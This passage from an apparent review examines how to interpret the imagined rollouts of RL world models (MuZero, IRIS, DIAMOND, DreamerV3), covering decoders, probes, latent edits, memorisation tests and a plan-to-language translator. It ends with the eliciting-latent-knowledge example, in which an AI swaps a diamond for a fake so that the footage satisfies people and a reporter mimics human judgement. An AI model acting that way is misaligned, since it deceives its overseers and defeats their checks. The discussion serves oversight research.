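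Besides saving time, the policy prior steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This effect can be strong. Under the search formula, after 100 simulations from a state, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.125, while one with a prior of 0.5 would get 6.25. Average returns lie between 0 and 1, so the search may never try the action with the 0.01 prior. He et al. checked the effect on Cart Pole agents early in training and found smaller value errors along the paths explored with the prior than along those explored without it.

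The same pattern matters when an overseer questions an agent about its expectations. Imagined rollouts are least reliable for actions the agent would hardly ever take, and overseers often ask about those actions, such as a robot stopping halfway through a task. A rollout of an unlikely action also does little to explain why the agent rejected it. The search may have barely explored that action, in which case the policy prior explains the rejection.

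### Decoded boards and screens

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, which they revised in 2025, turned MuZero's imagined states into pictures. They trained agents on Go with a 9 by 9 board, on Gomoku, in which the first player to place five stones in a row wins, and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each agent learned together with a decoder:

L = L_MuZero + λ_d L_decoder + λ_c L_consistency

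L_decoder measures the difference between the decoded pictures and the real observations, for the encoded state and the five imagined states that follow it. L_consistency, like the contrastive term, brings imagined states closer to encoded ones. The weights were λ_d = 1 and λ_c = 0 for the board games, and λ_d = 25 and λ_c = 1 for Atari, where pictures are harder to decode.

Guei and colleagues first checked whether the decoder affected playing strength. They measured strength by Elo rating in the board games, with the agent without a decoder fixed at 1,000, and by average score in the Atari games.

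| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues reasonably conclude that the decoder has no significant overall effect on play. In Go, the version with a decoder led by 89 points, which means it won about 62.5% of its 200 games against the version without one, but this difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. When they varied the weights of the two added losses, the Go rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

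To produce the pictures, they encoded a real position, fed the moves actually played through the dynamics function, and decoded the imagined states after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. The Gomoku pictures were less accurate, probably because its board is larger, and a few stones were misplaced even in pictures of states encoded directly from real positions. In the Atari games, mistakes increased with the number of steps. They were worst for small moving objects, including the ball in Pong and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, and the score display tended to blur.

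The five-step training unroll seems to matter for Atari. Guei and colleagues projected whole games of decoded pictures onto their main directions of variation and compared them with the real observations. Pictures decoded after five imagined steps followed the real game in all five cases. When the model ran from the first observation to the end of the game without new observations, the pictures stayed close to the real game only for the board games.

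Guei and colleagues attribute the contrast to visual complexity. Another likely reason is that in a board game, the current board and the action almost determine the next observation. A move in Gomoku adds one stone at the point the action specifies, and the test supplied the opponent's moves as well as the agent's. The model could produce the next board mostly by copying the old one and adding a stone, though in Go it must also remove captured stones. The clear boards show that the dynamics function tracks the position, but not that it predicts the opponent's moves.

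A decoder can omit an object that the agent represents. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't draw the ball, the most important object on the screen, even from encoded states, before the model had predicted anything. Yet an agent could hardly average 359 points without following the ball, and every decision MuZero makes depends on the encoded state, so that state must contain information about the ball. The ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the error of a decoder trained to match the whole picture.

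### How the search copes with errors

Errors in imagined states don't necessarily cause errors in play. Guei and colleagues decoded part of a search tree in Gomoku and found that the pictures were clear for legal positions and blurry for impossible ones, such as two stones on one point. MuZero excludes illegal moves only for the real decision, so it can reach impossible positions deeper in the tree. It also keeps searching after an imagined game is over, and in one branch White completes five in a row after Black has already won.

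That late five in a row did not change the value estimate, which still correctly predicted a win for Black. Guei and colleagues checked this on 500 games and found that values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end. This is what MuZero should have learned, because its training treats a finished game as a state that never changes. A person looking at the decoded board would think that White had five in a row and might win, but the value used in the search still favored Black. Any picture decoded from a value-equivalent model should therefore be shown with the value estimate.

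The search also averages many value estimates. If μ is the true value of an action and δᵢ is the error in the i-th estimate, the average of n estimates is

μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n

Averaging cancels errors of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, but not three errors of +0.2. To find out which case is more realistic, Guei and colleagues averaged the value estimates over 1, 15 or 30 consecutive positions in a game. Fifteen positions is the typical depth of a search with 400 simulations in Go, or 50 in Pong, and is well beyond the five steps ahead that the model is trained to predict. In Go, averaging greatly reduced the error, which suggests that the model overestimates about as often as it underestimates. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors leaned consistently in one direction, though they stayed within a narrow range.

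This is good evidence that MuZero tolerates errors, but Guei and colleagues' phrase "correct errors" is too strong. Their measure compares the values of imagined states with those of encoded states, so it misses any mistake that both share. It also follows moves that were actually played, whereas a search tree includes unlikely moves, for which He and colleagues found larger errors. The mathematical argument that the search still converges on the best move assumes that the average error shrinks to zero, which is the point in question. Averaging changes only the value of an action, so it doesn't correct the imagined states or their pictures.

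Playing strength is a more direct test. If search copes with model errors, larger searches should help, or at least do no harm. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations made the agents stronger. In Pong, the number of simulations made no difference, since the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, presumably because errors deep in the tree began to outweigh the benefit of searching further. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast in the original MuZero. In Go, it performed about as well as a search that used the real rules, even with about 100 times as much thinking time as in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations.

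### What a decoder changes

Guei and colleagues trained each decoder together with its agent, so the decoder influenced what the latent states contain, as in Dreamer. In the two-room example, training this way would penalise the shared latent state and push the encoder to separate red from blue. The pictures would then show the correct colour, and a viewer might conclude that MuZero represents colour, when only the agent trained with a decoder does.

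*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero made its model slightly more accurate but didn't qualitatively change its behaviour. But according to the theory of value equivalence, models with very different contents can support equally good play, so two agents with the same score could differ in everything that a decoder would show.

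Guei and colleagues' tests on Breakout suggest that the added losses affect what can be decoded. When λ_d was 15 or less, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong. At 25 or more they were much better, and the consistency loss made them clearer still. Low weights may have left the decoder itself undertrained, so this doesn't prove that the latent states lacked the information. It does show that the Atari pictures depended on training the agent strongly to make its latent states decodable. The consistency loss may have changed the agent as well. With it, the Breakout score was higher at three of the four decoder weights they tried. The comparison of Atari agents with and without a decoder used the consistency loss in both versions, so it can't show how either agent differs from ordinary MuZero.

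A cleaner experiment would be to freeze an ordinary MuZero agent and train two decoders, one on its encoded states and one on its imagined states. Two are necessary because the two kinds of state may lie in different regions, as they did in MountainCar. If both decoders recovered the ball's position on games kept out of training, the information would have to be in the original agent. However, as with the Game of Life, a powerful decoder might compute some of the answer itself.

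Designers could also make the latent state easier to read from the start, but researchers would then be studying a different agent. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces MuZero's single latent vector with a set of slots meant to hold separate objects, and runs the search over them. A researcher could then decode one object at a time, including a small ball that might be lost when decoding the whole screen. But value equivalence applies to slots too, so a slot could still omit anything that doesn't affect reward.

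### How much the search affects the move

MuZero runs its model to imagine rollouts before every move. To test whether it uses them, Hamrick and colleagues switched the search on and off for different purposes. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, Go, Sokoban and simulated robots, with ten training runs each. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

An agent that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using the full search only to compute training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning is most useful while the agent is learning. He and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that, after training, planning before each move did not significantly improve on the policy network alone in most domains, even with large searches.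 Shallow searches were often enough, and agents that planned only two steps ahead did surprisingly well even in Go.

The policy network learns by imitating the results of earlier searches, so it gradually comes to recommend what a search would. If it has become nearly optimal, a search adds little. MuZero then resembles DreamerV3, and the rollouts that matter are the ones its policy learned from. Earlier versions of the model produced those rollouts, so decoding the current model won't reproduce them.

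The finding isn't universal. In Go, longer searches made Schrittwieser and colleagues' agent much stronger. In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, He and colleagues found that full MuZero did substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training. Part of that benefit may come from the value network, which the full search also uses, and part from testing the policy network by sampling actions from its probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

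Average scores are also an imprecise measure of how much an agent uses its search. A search could change many moves without affecting the score, if the alternatives were equally good, or raise the score by preventing one disaster while leaving nearly every other move unchanged. A more direct measure is whether the search's results predict the agent's next action, which researchers have tried in Sokoban. With MuZero, one could also record every position in which the search and the policy network prefer different actions. If MuZero follows the search in such a position, the imagined states and values must have made the difference, and decoding the tree is most likely to explain the move there. When the two agree, the agent would probably have made the same move without imagining anything.

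## IRIS and DIAMOND: probing and editing the states behind the pictures

In IRIS and DIAMOND, two agents that learn Atari games, the policy receives pictures rather than the latent state used in Dreamer and MuZero, so anyone who watches a rollout sees the same frames that the policy trains on. But the frames alone don't show what the world model represented when it generated them, so researchers have probed the activations inside such models and edited them to see what changes.

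### How the two models generate a frame

Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built IRIS from an autoencoder and a transformer. The autoencoder compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 tokens from a learned vocabulary of 512, which amounts to 16 × 9 = 144 bits per frame. Each step of a rollout then goes as follows:

1. The decoder turns the current tokens into a picture, and the policy picks an action from that picture and its memory of earlier ones.
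2. The transformer reads the recent tokens and actions and predicts the reward and whether the episode ends.
3. The transformer draws the 16 tokens of the next frame one at a time, each depending on those already drawn.

In the real game, the autoencoder processes each frame before the policy receives it, so that the frame resembles those from training. The transformer isn't used to choose the action.

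DIAMOND has no tokens. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, based it on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. During training, they add noise to a real next frame x to get x̃, and the network D learns to restore the frame from x̃ and the recent frames and actions:

loss = ‖D(x̃ₜ₊₁, past frames, past actions) − xₜ₊₁‖²

To imagine a frame, the model starts from pure noise and denoises it in three passes. It then adds the finished frame to the past frames it uses to generate the next one. A separate network predicts rewards and the end of the episode, so an imagined frame showing a broken brick doesn't show that the agent expects points for breaking it.

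Each agent learned from about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, IRIS averaged 1.05 over 26 games and DIAMOND 1.46.

IRIS's policy receives only decoded pictures, so it has no access to anything those pictures leave out. MuZero, by contrast, could still follow the Breakout ball that its decoder left out. In Alien, Micheli and colleagues found that IRIS's autoencoder often erased the player's character, switched colours and put rewards in the wrong place. Increasing the number of tokens per frame to 64 let the autoencoder draw the objects in Alien correctly. It also raised the score by 36% in Alien, more than doubled it in Asterix and multiplied it by five in Bank Heist.

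### Why a sharp frame is weak evidence

If a diffusion model has only one pass to clean up pure noise, its best prediction is the average of all possible next frames. Alonso and colleagues show this effect in Boxing, where the policy controls the white player and the model can't predict the black one. With one pass, the white player is sharp and the black player is blurred, but with several passes both are sharp.

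Suppose the black player is equally likely to step left or right. One pass draws a faint figure in each place. With more passes, the partly cleaned image starts to favour one place, and later passes complete the figure there. The same trained network produces both images, and the extra sharpness comes from the sampling. Alonso and colleagues chose three passes because a blurred average may not resemble anything in the real game, which makes it poor training material. However, the blurred image is more informative about what the model can't predict.

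Running several rollouts from the same starting point reveals uncertainty that a single rollout does not show. Micheli and colleagues ran four IRIS rollouts in Kung Fu Master from a frame that contained only the player. The rollouts had different numbers and types of enemies. Any one of them, viewed alone, would have suggested that the model expected those particular enemies.

A sequence of sharp, normal-looking frames can also show impossible events. Alonso and colleagues trained a larger version of DIAMOND's world model on 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and let people play inside it. Players could jump again in mid-air, which the real game doesn't allow, because the recordings contained too few such attempts for the model to learn that they fail. When a player walked up to a wall, the model sometimes lost information about the player's situation and generated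 a different weapon or another part of the map.

Some errors are visible only across frames. In Asterix, IRIS drew the same object as an enemy, then a reward, then an enemy, then a reward. The change affects only a few pixels, but the policy should avoid enemies and collect rewards. DIAMOND made no such errors in the sequences that Alonso and colleagues compared, and they attribute its higher scores partly to this consistency.

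### Probes on Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed the internal states of both models on Breakout and Pong. Zhang read the true positions and scores from the Atari machine's memory for 10,000 frames per game, trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one for every layer, and tested them on held-out frames. The table gives the share of variance each probe explained in Breakout, at the best layer for each quantity.

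| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
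| Shuffled answers | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The perfect results for the paddle and the game score are weak evidence about the world models, since a linear probe on the raw pixels does equally well. The models' results differ from the pixels' only for the ball. Even there, a value of 0.58 leaves a typical error of about 65% of the ball's normal vertical spread, so the probe can estimate the ball's height roughly, but not accurately enough to guide a paddle. Ball position was easier to recover in Pong, where linear probes explained 97% of its variance for IRIS and 98% for DIAMOND.

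The controls are also weaker than they seem. A probe that learned only the average would score about 0, so −0.5 on shuffled answers means the probes were fitting noise. A colour frame has 12,288 pixel values and each probe trained on only 8,000 frames, so the probes on raw pixels likely overfit too. The pixel probe may have failed on the ball because it had too many inputs, so the gap between −1.31 and 0.85 probably overstates how much the world model adds.

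Overfitting may also explain an odd pattern in DIAMOND. Its network shrinks the image to a coarse summary, the bottleneck, and then expands it again, while side connections carry fine detail past the bottleneck. Linear probes for the ball's position scored as low as −1.45 in the early layers but 0.81 at the bottleneck. The bottleneck gets its information about the image through those early layers, so they must have contained the ball's position in some form. In one late layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe 0.91. Zhang concludes that such layers store the position nonlinearly.

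In IRIS, probes scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position on the autoencoder and only slightly higher, 0.85, on the transformer. Zhang suggests that the autoencoder represents where things are and the transformer models how they change, but concedes that probes on single frames can't fully test this. Such probes measure what a model represents about a frame it has received, but don't show whether a state ten steps into a rollout still contains the ball, or whether any state contains the ball's speed.

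### Shifting a state along a probe direction

A probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores, so Zhang also intervened, taking the direction ŵ along which a linear probe reads a quantity such as the ball's position and pushing the states in the middle of IRIS's transformer along it:

h′ = h + αŵ

The size of the push, α, correlated at 0.96 or more with the change in the transformer's next-token predictions. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses these representations.

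That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A larger push in almost any direction should change a network's output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also shows only that the predictions changed, so it can't distinguish a ball that moved to the intended place from one that vanished. The changes were small, too, with a KL divergence at α = 40 of 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. For a token with two equally likely values, that is like raising the probability of one value from 50% to about 53% and 63%, respectively. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but an equal push may correspond to a larger movement of the paddle than of the ball.

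Zhang also examined the transformer's 40 attention heads. Each of the 16 tokens covers one square of a 4 by 4 grid on the screen, and the four most selective heads concentrated on different parts of that grid. Zhang describes heads as attending to tokens that overlap with game objects, but the attention maps average each head's attention to fixed positions. They can therefore show that a head favours the bricks, but not that it follows the moving ball.

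Replacing tokens gave somewhat better evidence about objects. Overwriting the token for the corner that contains the score and some bricks changed about half of the predicted tokens. In Breakout, the effect of overwriting a token correlated moderately with its distance from the ball (0.56), but in Pong the correlation was only 0.13.

Even a perfect intervention of this kind would show only that the world model uses the information. In the real game, IRIS's policy acts without the transformer, so editing the transformer's state can't change the next move. In a rollout, the edit could change the next picture and therefore the imagined action. To test the policy, a researcher would have to decode the edited state into a picture and check whether the policy responds to it as it would to a real frame with the ball in the same place.

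### One edit, then twelve steps alone

A stricter test is to edit the model's state and check whether it then predicts the intended future. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran such a test in August on a much simpler world, with two discs bouncing off each other and the walls of a square arena. Their recurrent model receives noisy positions and velocities as numbers and keeps a 192-dimensional latent state. They wanted to change one disc's velocity inside that state and have the model predict the resulting motion, including any collisions.

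They built the edit in four stages:

1. They ran the model twice on the same history, once with the real observation at step 7 and once with one velocity component changed. The difference between the two latent states shows how the model itself registers the change.
2. From 1,024 such differences, they extracted the r directions that account for most of the variation. Call the matrix of these directions U.
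3. They fitted a linear formula that takes the discs' true positions and velocities and the requested change, and returns r coefficients, c.
4. On new cases, they added the edit once, z* = z + Uc, and let the model run for 12 steps without observations or further edits.

They then compared the rollout with a simulator in which the disc's velocity had actually changed. They counted a case as a success only if it met every criterion, including no change in quantities that the velocity change should not affect.

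Edits built from one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that worked. Two discs have four velocity components in total, so this would be unsurprising if the latent state depended linearly on velocity. But Liu and Chen don't match the four directions to those components, and they stress that four is not the dimension of the model's state.

After fixing the procedure, they trained three new models and fitted the edit afresh to each. The table gives the share of successful cases.

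| New model | No collision in either future | Collision in the unedited future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third model fell short in the cases without collisions, but two passes out of three were enough to meet the standard Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models. Edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment didn't produce the requested future either. The random edits supply the control that Zhang's experiment lacked, and the comparison with a simulator checks that the change was the right one.

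The method also worked on edits it had not been fitted to. When Liu and Chen changed both velocity components of a disc at once, the formula fitted to single changes succeeded in a median of 90% of cases, compared with 97% when they gave the model the changed observation directly. An edit fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two models out of three.

Edits to a disc's position failed, but they would have looked completely successful without comparisons to a random edit and no edit. Liu and Chen moved a disc by 0.05 to 0.20, which is less than its radius of 0.25, and the rollout passed the basic accuracy test in all three models used for development. Rollouts with a random edit or no edit also passed, evidently because the shift changed the future by less than the test's tolerance.

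The success with velocities has limits. The formula needs the discs' true physical state, which someone overseeing a robot would rarely have. The model had also trained on trajectories with edited velocities. A version trained only on ordinary trajectories still handled 88% of two-component changes when it received them as observations, so the model can follow an altered future without that training. But Liu and Chen didn't build the four-direction edit for that version.

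### Where the edit goes

In September, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the edit through the rollout in *Compact but Moving*. At every step, they subtracted the unedited latent state from the edited one and measured how much of the difference's squared length still lay along the original four directions. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% did.

Part of this follows from physics. Each step lasts 0.25 time units, so a velocity change of 0.4 has become a position change of 0.1 by the next step, and the latent state has to register both. A better prediction of where the edit goes uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that says how a small change in each of the 192 numbers affects each number at the next step. If δ₀ is the original edit, then after k steps the difference should be roughly

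δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ … J₁ J₀ δ₀

Chen and Liu applied the same matrices to the four original directions, which gives a new set of at most four directions at every step. The new set captured 86.9–97.4% of the difference after one step and 87.8–98.3% after twelve. The edit stays mostly within these few directions, but the directions change throughout the rollout, and they change differently in every rollout.

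To check that these directions matter for the future, they took an unedited rollout at a later step, added the predicted δₖ and let the model continue. On a scale where 0 is the unedited rollout and 1 is as good as the original edit, the restarted rollouts scored between 0.74 and 1.03. Of the ten models trained, nine passed a basic health check, and this part of the test succeeded in all nine. Two of those failed further requirements that checked whether the effect was specific to the intended edit, so seven succeeded completely.

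Three LSTM models, which have a different recurrent design, gave similar results. For these models, Chen and Liu used six directions and computed the edit from the latent state that the changed observation would have produced, which is easier than predicting the edit from a request.

The linear approximation is also inaccurate for the full effect of an edit. Using the unedited state's local behaviour to predict how the next eight steps would change gave a typical error of between 19% and 116% of the actual change.

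A probe fitted to encoded states measures fixed directions, so it may miss information in imagined states that has moved to other directions after a few steps. The experiments are a good reason to test probes separately at each depth of a rollout, although they track where an edit goes, which is not quite the same as where the model stores a disc's velocity. They do not test how an agent chooses actions, because the model has no policy and every action in the tests was zero.

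### Rollouts that replay training episodes

An imagined rollout can match the real game because the model has learned how the game works, or because it has memorised that particular episode. In *Imagined Memorisation*, Ng (2026) tested DreamerV3 and IRIS for memorisation on four Atari games. The method, membership inference, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given episode was in its training data. Ng adapted three families of attack:

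- A reconstruction attack gives the model the start of an episode and the recorded actions, then compares the imagined frames with the real ones. An unusually close match suggests that the model trained on the episode.
- A loss attack measures how well the model predicts the recorded transitions, on the assumption that it predicts familiar ones better.
- An adversarial-action attack feeds in actions chosen to disturb the rollout and uses the resulting divergence as the signal.

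The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training episode looks more familiar than a randomly chosen one from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. For IRIS on Ms. Pac-Man, the reconstruction attack reached 0.999 and identified 98% of the training episodes while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Ng reports this AUC for 30-step rollouts in one workshop abstract and for 45-step rollouts in another abstract.

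That was the strongest result. For DreamerV3 on Krull, reconstruction reached only 0.682. The adversarial-action attack also found a difference there, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but even a small difference can produce a p-value that low. On the same IRIS model for Ms. Pac-Man, the loss attack identified none of the training episodes at the 1% threshold, and five of its eight evaluations were worse than guessing.

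Ng's explanation is that different policies collected the training episodes and the outside ones, so the two groups contained different situations. If the outside episodes are more predictable, a model can have a lower loss on them without having trained on them. Ng argues that this mismatch makes the loss attack unreliable but doesn't affect the comparison of pictures, and concludes that memorisation is mainly in the path through the decoder.

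But the mismatch could also inflate the reconstruction score. A model will reconstruct unfamiliar situations badly even if it has memorised nothing, and the attack would then be detecting which policy had played. Holding back random episodes from the same policy before training would remove this problem. Another useful test would be to encode and decode the real frames without any rollout. If the autoencoder alone still reconstructed training episodes much better than outside ones, it would account for at least part of the 0.999, and the transformer might have memorised much less.

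If the result holds up under such checks, it weakens comparisons of imagined and real video that replay recorded actions, because a model that has memorized the episode will pass them even if it cannot predict the effects of other actions. In Micheli and colleagues' best example, IRIS reproduced a Pong rally to the pixel from two frames and the recorded actions. The rally came from a test episode, which makes simple copying less likely, but Pong rallies resemble one another, so the training data may have included a very similar one.

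Memorising an episode does not help a model predict the effects of actions the agent has not taken. If the rollout still follows the recorded episode after the actions have changed, the model is replaying what it memorised. A better test is to change an action or a velocity partway through and compare the result with the output of a simulator given the same change, as Liu and Chen did with their discs.

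## Somniloquy: putting an imagined plan into words

Even when the pictures of a rollout are accurate, the viewer has to work out what the agent is about to do and which changes on the screen matter. Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, trained a network to describe DreamerV3's imagined rollouts in words before the agent acts. They call the method Somniloquy, which means sleep talking, and want its descriptions to cover the state of the world as well as the actions. For example, if a household robot's only output is that it will wipe the table, its owner doesn't know whether it predicts that there will be objects there or what it would do with them.

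### Training the translator

Somniloquy adds a narrator and a translator to DreamerV3. The narrator is a set of hand-written rules. It takes the simulator's true state over several steps, such as the positions of the robot and the objects, and produces a description of what happened. The translator is a transformer that takes the latent states for the same steps and learns to produce the same description. Training goes like this:

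1. As the agent acts, the computer records the true state along with each image, action and reward.
2. DreamerV3 turns a recorded sequence of images and actions into encoded states.
3. The narrator describes the same sequence from the recorded true states.
4. The translator predicts the description word by word from the encoded states, and training penalises it for giving the correct word a low probability.

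After training, neither the translator nor the agent needs the true state. By default, the translation errors also train the world model:

L = L_Dreamer + 10 × L_translation

The latent states therefore become easier to translate, much as training a decoder together with an agent makes them easier to draw. In a comparison version, Barker and Leonetti prevented translation from altering the latent states.

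The translator is trained on encoded states, but it has to translate imagined states to describe a plan. Like a post-hoc decoder, it may therefore receive states unlike any it was trained on.

### Translating a plan and then carrying it out

To test the translator, Barker and Leonetti had the agent imagine a 16-step plan, translated the imagined states, and then carried out the plan in the simulator. They compared the translation with the narrator's description of what actually happened. They did this for 15 episodes at regular points during training.

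For deterministic environments, they measured the agreement with BLEU-4, a score from machine translation. Let pₙ be the share of the translation's runs of n consecutive words that also appear in the narrator's description. Then

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

where B lowers the score of translations that are too short. A perfect match scores 1.

For a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to random places, Barker and Leonetti instead translated 30 plans from the same starting state and counted how often each destination came up. They compared these frequencies p̂ᵢ with the true probabilities pᵢ using the total variation distance:

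TVD = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

If a teleporter sends the agent north or east with equal probability, and 18 of 30 translations mention north while the other 12 mention east, the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

| Environment | Task | Translation | Reward when translation can shape the latent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a 2D survival game | Gather resources and craft items | Consistently high BLEU-4 | No significant difference |
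| AI2THOR, a 3D household simulator | Pick up different objects in a kitchen | Good BLEU-4, but lower and more variable during training | Apparently higher and steadier |
| MiniGrid with teleporters | Reach a goal | Frequencies "somewhat accurately" match the true ones | Steadier |

The results are averages over five training runs, which lasted about 250,000 steps in Crafter, 400,000 in AI2THOR and 120,000 in MiniGrid. Barker and Leonetti plot the scores as curves without stating values, so the table gives their descriptions of the scores.

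A translation can get a high BLEU-4 score despite a serious error. Suppose the narrator's description is "I will pick up the red cup and put it in the sink", and the translation is identical except that it ends in "bin". Twelve of its 13 words match, as do 11 of its 12 pairs, 10 of its 11 runs of three words and 9 of its 10 runs of four. The score is (12/13 × 11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10)^¼ ≈ 0.91, even though the translation gives the wrong destination for the cup. If a narrator reuses its phrases, its descriptions of different plans will also resemble each other. The main paper gives no baseline, such as the score for a description of a different plan, to show how much of the agreement comes from shared phrasing.

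The translator may also have learned facts about the game world instead of reading them from the latent states. Crafter normally generates a new world for every episode, but Barker and Leonetti kept the same world throughout each training run to make it deterministic. If a lake always lies next to a certain tree, the translator can mention the lake whenever the latent state encodes the tree. The sentence would be true, but not evidence that the agent expected a lake. Testing the translator in worlds it has never described would expose this.

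In MiniGrid, some of the remaining distance is sampling error. With 30 samples of a fifty-fifty choice, even a perfect model with a perfect translator would have an average distance of about 0.07. The measure also doesn't depend on which sentence belongs to which rollout, so a translator that named destinations at random, in the right proportions, would score well without using the imagined states.

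The comparison version, in which translation could not alter the latent states, gives better evidence about what DreamerV3 represents. It worked about as well as the other version, so the states already contained most of what the translator needed, apart from anything the translator had learned about the environment or could infer.

Barker and Leonetti also used the translator to train policies, which is a demanding test of its sentences. They trained a world model on 50,000 steps of random movement in a small grid world, without rewards, and then froze it. They then trained new policies entirely inside the model, each with a goal such as "go to the red key". Each policy received a reward of 1 at the first imagined state where the translation of the rollout so far contained the goal. After 100 updates, the policies for all four goals succeeded in every real test episode.

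A policy trained this way benefits from any imagined state that the translator wrongly describes as success, just as the Doom controller benefited from fireballs that vanished. Its success in the real grid is therefore good evidence that the translator described imagined states correctly, at least for four simple events in one fixed grid. The sentences also determined what the policy learned to do in this experiment, but they had no such influence in the 16-step tests. A DreamerV3 agent acting normally chooses each action afresh from its latest observation, so it may depart from the plan it has just described.

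### A wrong model or a wrong translation

When the translation and the narrator's description differ, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the world model imagined the wrong future or the translator misdescribed the right one. They count this among their main limitations. If the translation puts the cup in the bin and the cup ends up in the sink, the model may have imagined the bin. The translation would then accurately report a mistaken expectation, which is what an overseer wants, but it would still lower the score.

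Agreement can also mislead, because the narrator supplies both the training descriptions and the description used for comparison. If the narrator's rule produced "picked up the cup" whenever the gripper closed near a cup, even if the cup slipped out, the translator would learn to describe slips as successes. The narrator would describe the real slip in the same words, so the score would be perfect even if the latent state correctly represented the cup as being on the floor.

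Two more comparisons would help locate an error. After the agent carries out a plan, researchers could encode the real images and translate those states too. Bansal and colleagues made a similar three-row comparison with pictures. If the translation of the real states is right and the translation of the imagined states is wrong, the dynamics model is probably at fault, unless the translator fails on imagined states in general. Researchers could also use DreamerV3's decoder to draw the imagined states. If the picture and the sentence both show the cup in the bin, the model probably imagined it there.

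### The diamond in the vault

Checking sentences against decoded pictures works only when the pictures show what matters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which they don't. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that will follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries them out.

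Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One such sequence might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The predicted footage would look fine, but the predictor had to compute what the camera would show after the swap, so its latent state may encode that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a system to report such facts, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge.

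The predictor might also predict the footage correctly without registering the swap. Footage of a diamond on a pedestal usually keeps showing the diamond, so a crude predictor could be correct just by predicting no change. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside, because a report can't be dishonest about something the predictor never worked out.

Their first proposal is to train a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's latent state and answers questions about it. People label the cases they understand, and the hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases they don't. But the reporter could learn either of two methods. Write z for the latent state, D(z) for the predicted footage, and J for the judgement a person would reach after watching that footage:

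direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = J(D(z))

The direct translator converts the latent state into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The direct translator would find the point that contains the diamond and give the matching phrase. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

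| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the cases in the first two rows, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so training on those labels can't favour the direct translator. If people also label some fakes as the real diamond, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

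Better labels solve only part of the problem. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then make errors in training, but one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would not. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to people. AI assistants could teach people more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network may uncover some facts far more efficiently than any process people can follow.

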